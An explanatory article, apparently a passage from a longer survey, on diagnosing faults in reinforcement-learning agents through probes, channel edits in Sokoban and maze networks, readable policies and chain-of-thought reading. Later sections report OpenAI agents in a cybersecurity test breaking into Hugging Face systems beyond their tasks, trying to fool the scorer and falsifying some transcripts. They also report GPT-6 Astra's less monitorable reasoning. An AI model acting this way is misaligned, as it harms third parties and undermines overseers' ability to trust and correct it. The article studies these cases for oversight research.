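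The probes help explain why. At first, the agent plans to push the box straight onto the nearby target. If the researchers make it stand still for a few steps, the plan grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the planned push changes. In a similar set of levels, the agent could solve at least half of those with a corridor of length 2 without waiting, but needed three extra steps to do the same for length 14. The agent can find the solution, but it fails because it acts before its search has finished. This would be hard to diagnose by watching the agent fail.

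Writing the missing part of the plan into the network let the agent solve levels it had failed. But whoever makes the edit has to know how to solve each level and repeat the edit until the box has moved. Making the agent wait also let it solve the vast majority of these levels, without a probe or knowledge of the solution.

### Reading the channels directly

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar Sokoban agent and found that they often did not need probes. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand. Many stand for movement in one direction, so a high value in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. In total, 59 channels hold parts of the plan, 16 hold the next action or the positions of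 objects, and 21 fit no pattern the researchers could find.

To test these labels, they erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also tried to make the agent take a different action, either by editing the channels or by using probes. For box movements, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and using probes worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked best, at around 99%, but those channels are so close to the output that editing them is almost the same as choosing the action.

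Because the channels have stable meanings, the researchers could also interpret the weights that connect them. Some weights extend a path by one square in the same direction, and others make it turn a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to change the network itself. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent could hold longer paths and solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is weak evidence, and a useful repair would also have to preserve the agent's play on ordinary boards.

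### A network that runs to the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that was rewarded in training for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignores it and heads for the corner.

The researchers could explain part of this without looking inside the agent. They used three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, to predict the agent's choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

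In one layer of the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that track the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese but also something else. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

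Mini and colleagues measured this control as the average probability, per step, that the agent takes the direct route to a chosen square. In small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695, the agent has less than a 3% chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move or a pause. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

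None of this repaired the shortcut. A repair would make the agent favour the cheese more or the corner less. Mini and colleagues isolated one pattern of activity for the cheese and one for the corner. They got the cheese pattern, for example, by subtracting the activity in a maze without cheese from the activity in the same maze with it. Removing the cheese pattern made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and adding the corner pattern drew it to the corner, so both edits made the fault worse. But adding the cheese pattern didn't make the agent choose the cheese more often, and removing the corner pattern didn't make it choose the corner less often.

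### Compared with a policy built to be read

A decision tree that chooses an agent's actions is itself an accurate description of how they are chosen. With a neural agent, researchers have to check by experiment whether each claim about how it chooses is faithful. The Sokoban studies show that this can work well, but shortcuts are a difficult case. In Pong, where the opponent's paddle closely follows the ball, a probe trained on ordinary games to read the ball's height might be reading the paddle's instead. To tell which, researchers would need games in which the opponent stops following the ball, and those games expose the shortcut without any probe.

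*General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers a model of the environment from the agent's choices, without examining the network's activity, so the method doesn't depend on how the network is built. But the method is meant to prove that the agent has learned how the environment works, not to recover the model the agent uses to choose, so it is less help in finding out why a particular choice was wrong.

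A small tree has a clear advantage in coverage because a person can read all of it. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and still couldn't label 21 of them, and Mini and colleagues know they missed some of what tracks the cheese. A fault could be in the unexplained part. But reading a tree reveals nothing about the neural network that finds the objects for it, whereas researchers can place probes in any layer of a network. They have mostly done so in small game worlds. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, notes that there has been relatively little such work in robotics.

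A readable agent needs work before training, to list objects and choose the relations between them, while a neural agent needs it afterwards, when someone has to guess which concepts to look for. Bush and colleagues could make a good guess because Sokoban, unlike a street, is laid out on a grid where each square affects only its neighbours. The labels also apply only to the network they were made for, although Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a simple program that labelled the channels of four others. But the neural agent keeps its full performance, which matters most for tasks such as controlling walking robots, where distilled trees have done badly.

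Repairs have lasted better in readable policies. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in their Pong program, the change applied to every later game. Edits to a network's activity work only while someone keeps making them, much like the corrections to DreamerV3's internal state. Changes to the weights do last, but so far the only evidence that people can choose such changes by understanding the network comes from one large Sokoban level. The effects of retraining also last, but it needs examples of the right behaviour or a better reward.

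In none of these studies did people try to repair the same fault in both a readable agent and a neural one. The maze would suit such a test because the fault there is known and it would be easy to build a policy with named inputs, such as the direction of the cheese.

### Agents that write down their reasoning

A language model trained by reinforcement learning can write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts. Anyone who understands the task can read this reasoning, which seems to make probes unnecessary.

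OpenAI says it has used this text to study misbehaviour by coding agents inside the company. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026), the company has also said that reading it helped researchers reduce such behaviour, while a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called it valuable but "fragile".

Outside investigators used agents' written reasoning to study an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to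 get the answers. Many had been trying to cheat after mistakenly being given impossible tasks. These agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as the investigators know, it didn't. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but still took part.

Like the bridge robot's entry of 0.9, the false belief about the scorer is a wrong statement about the world that a person can read and that helps explain the behaviour. The robot's owner can correct the entry in one place, but the agents formed their belief during the test by reading a research paper about it, so there was no entry to correct.

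Reading the transcripts was also much harder than reading one number. They were so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. Even plain words could mislead the investigators, who first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

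Knowing what the agents were trying to do doesn't explain why training produced agents that would do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, treats these as separate parts of an investigation. The first part covers how the agents' reasoning developed, and the second covers whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The agents' written reasoning is direct evidence only for the first part.

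### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

This way of debugging works only if the text reveals the agent's reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less likely to include incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI had found in an earlier test that reasoning models struggle to control this text, and considered that good news for monitoring.

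OpenAI also says its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. But the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decrease on the company's standard evaluations too. The card also reports lower scores than Sol's at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026).

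Less informative reasoning doesn't mean worse behaviour. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied on the written reasoning, part of the difference could have arisen because Astra's reasoning was less informative. OpenAI says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

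Later models may write down even less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. The Sokoban agent already works like this on a small scale. It runs the same three layers three times before each move and never puts its plan into words, so researchers had to find the plan in its activity.

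### Is the text an internal model or a report about one?

A language model's written reasoning is part of how the agent works, unlike a heat map, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next and can affect what the agent does. But the network also does a lot of computation that never appears in the text, and the text may leave out reasons that mattered.

Researchers could test how much a sentence affects an agent's behaviour by changing it, as they did with the plans in Sokoban. They could take a transcript from the Hugging Face incident, change the sentence about what the scorer checks, and let the agent continue in a closed simulation. If the agent dropped its plan to fool the scorer, the sentence was contributing to the behaviour. If it kept the plan, the sentence may have been only a report, or the same belief may have been present elsewhere in the text or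 the network.

Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to treat the text as a source of leads. The Hugging Face investigators could compare the agents' reasoning with their actions and with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. A transcript with no mention of wrongdoing is weaker evidence, because it could come from an agent that did nothing wrong or from one that didn't write its reasons down.
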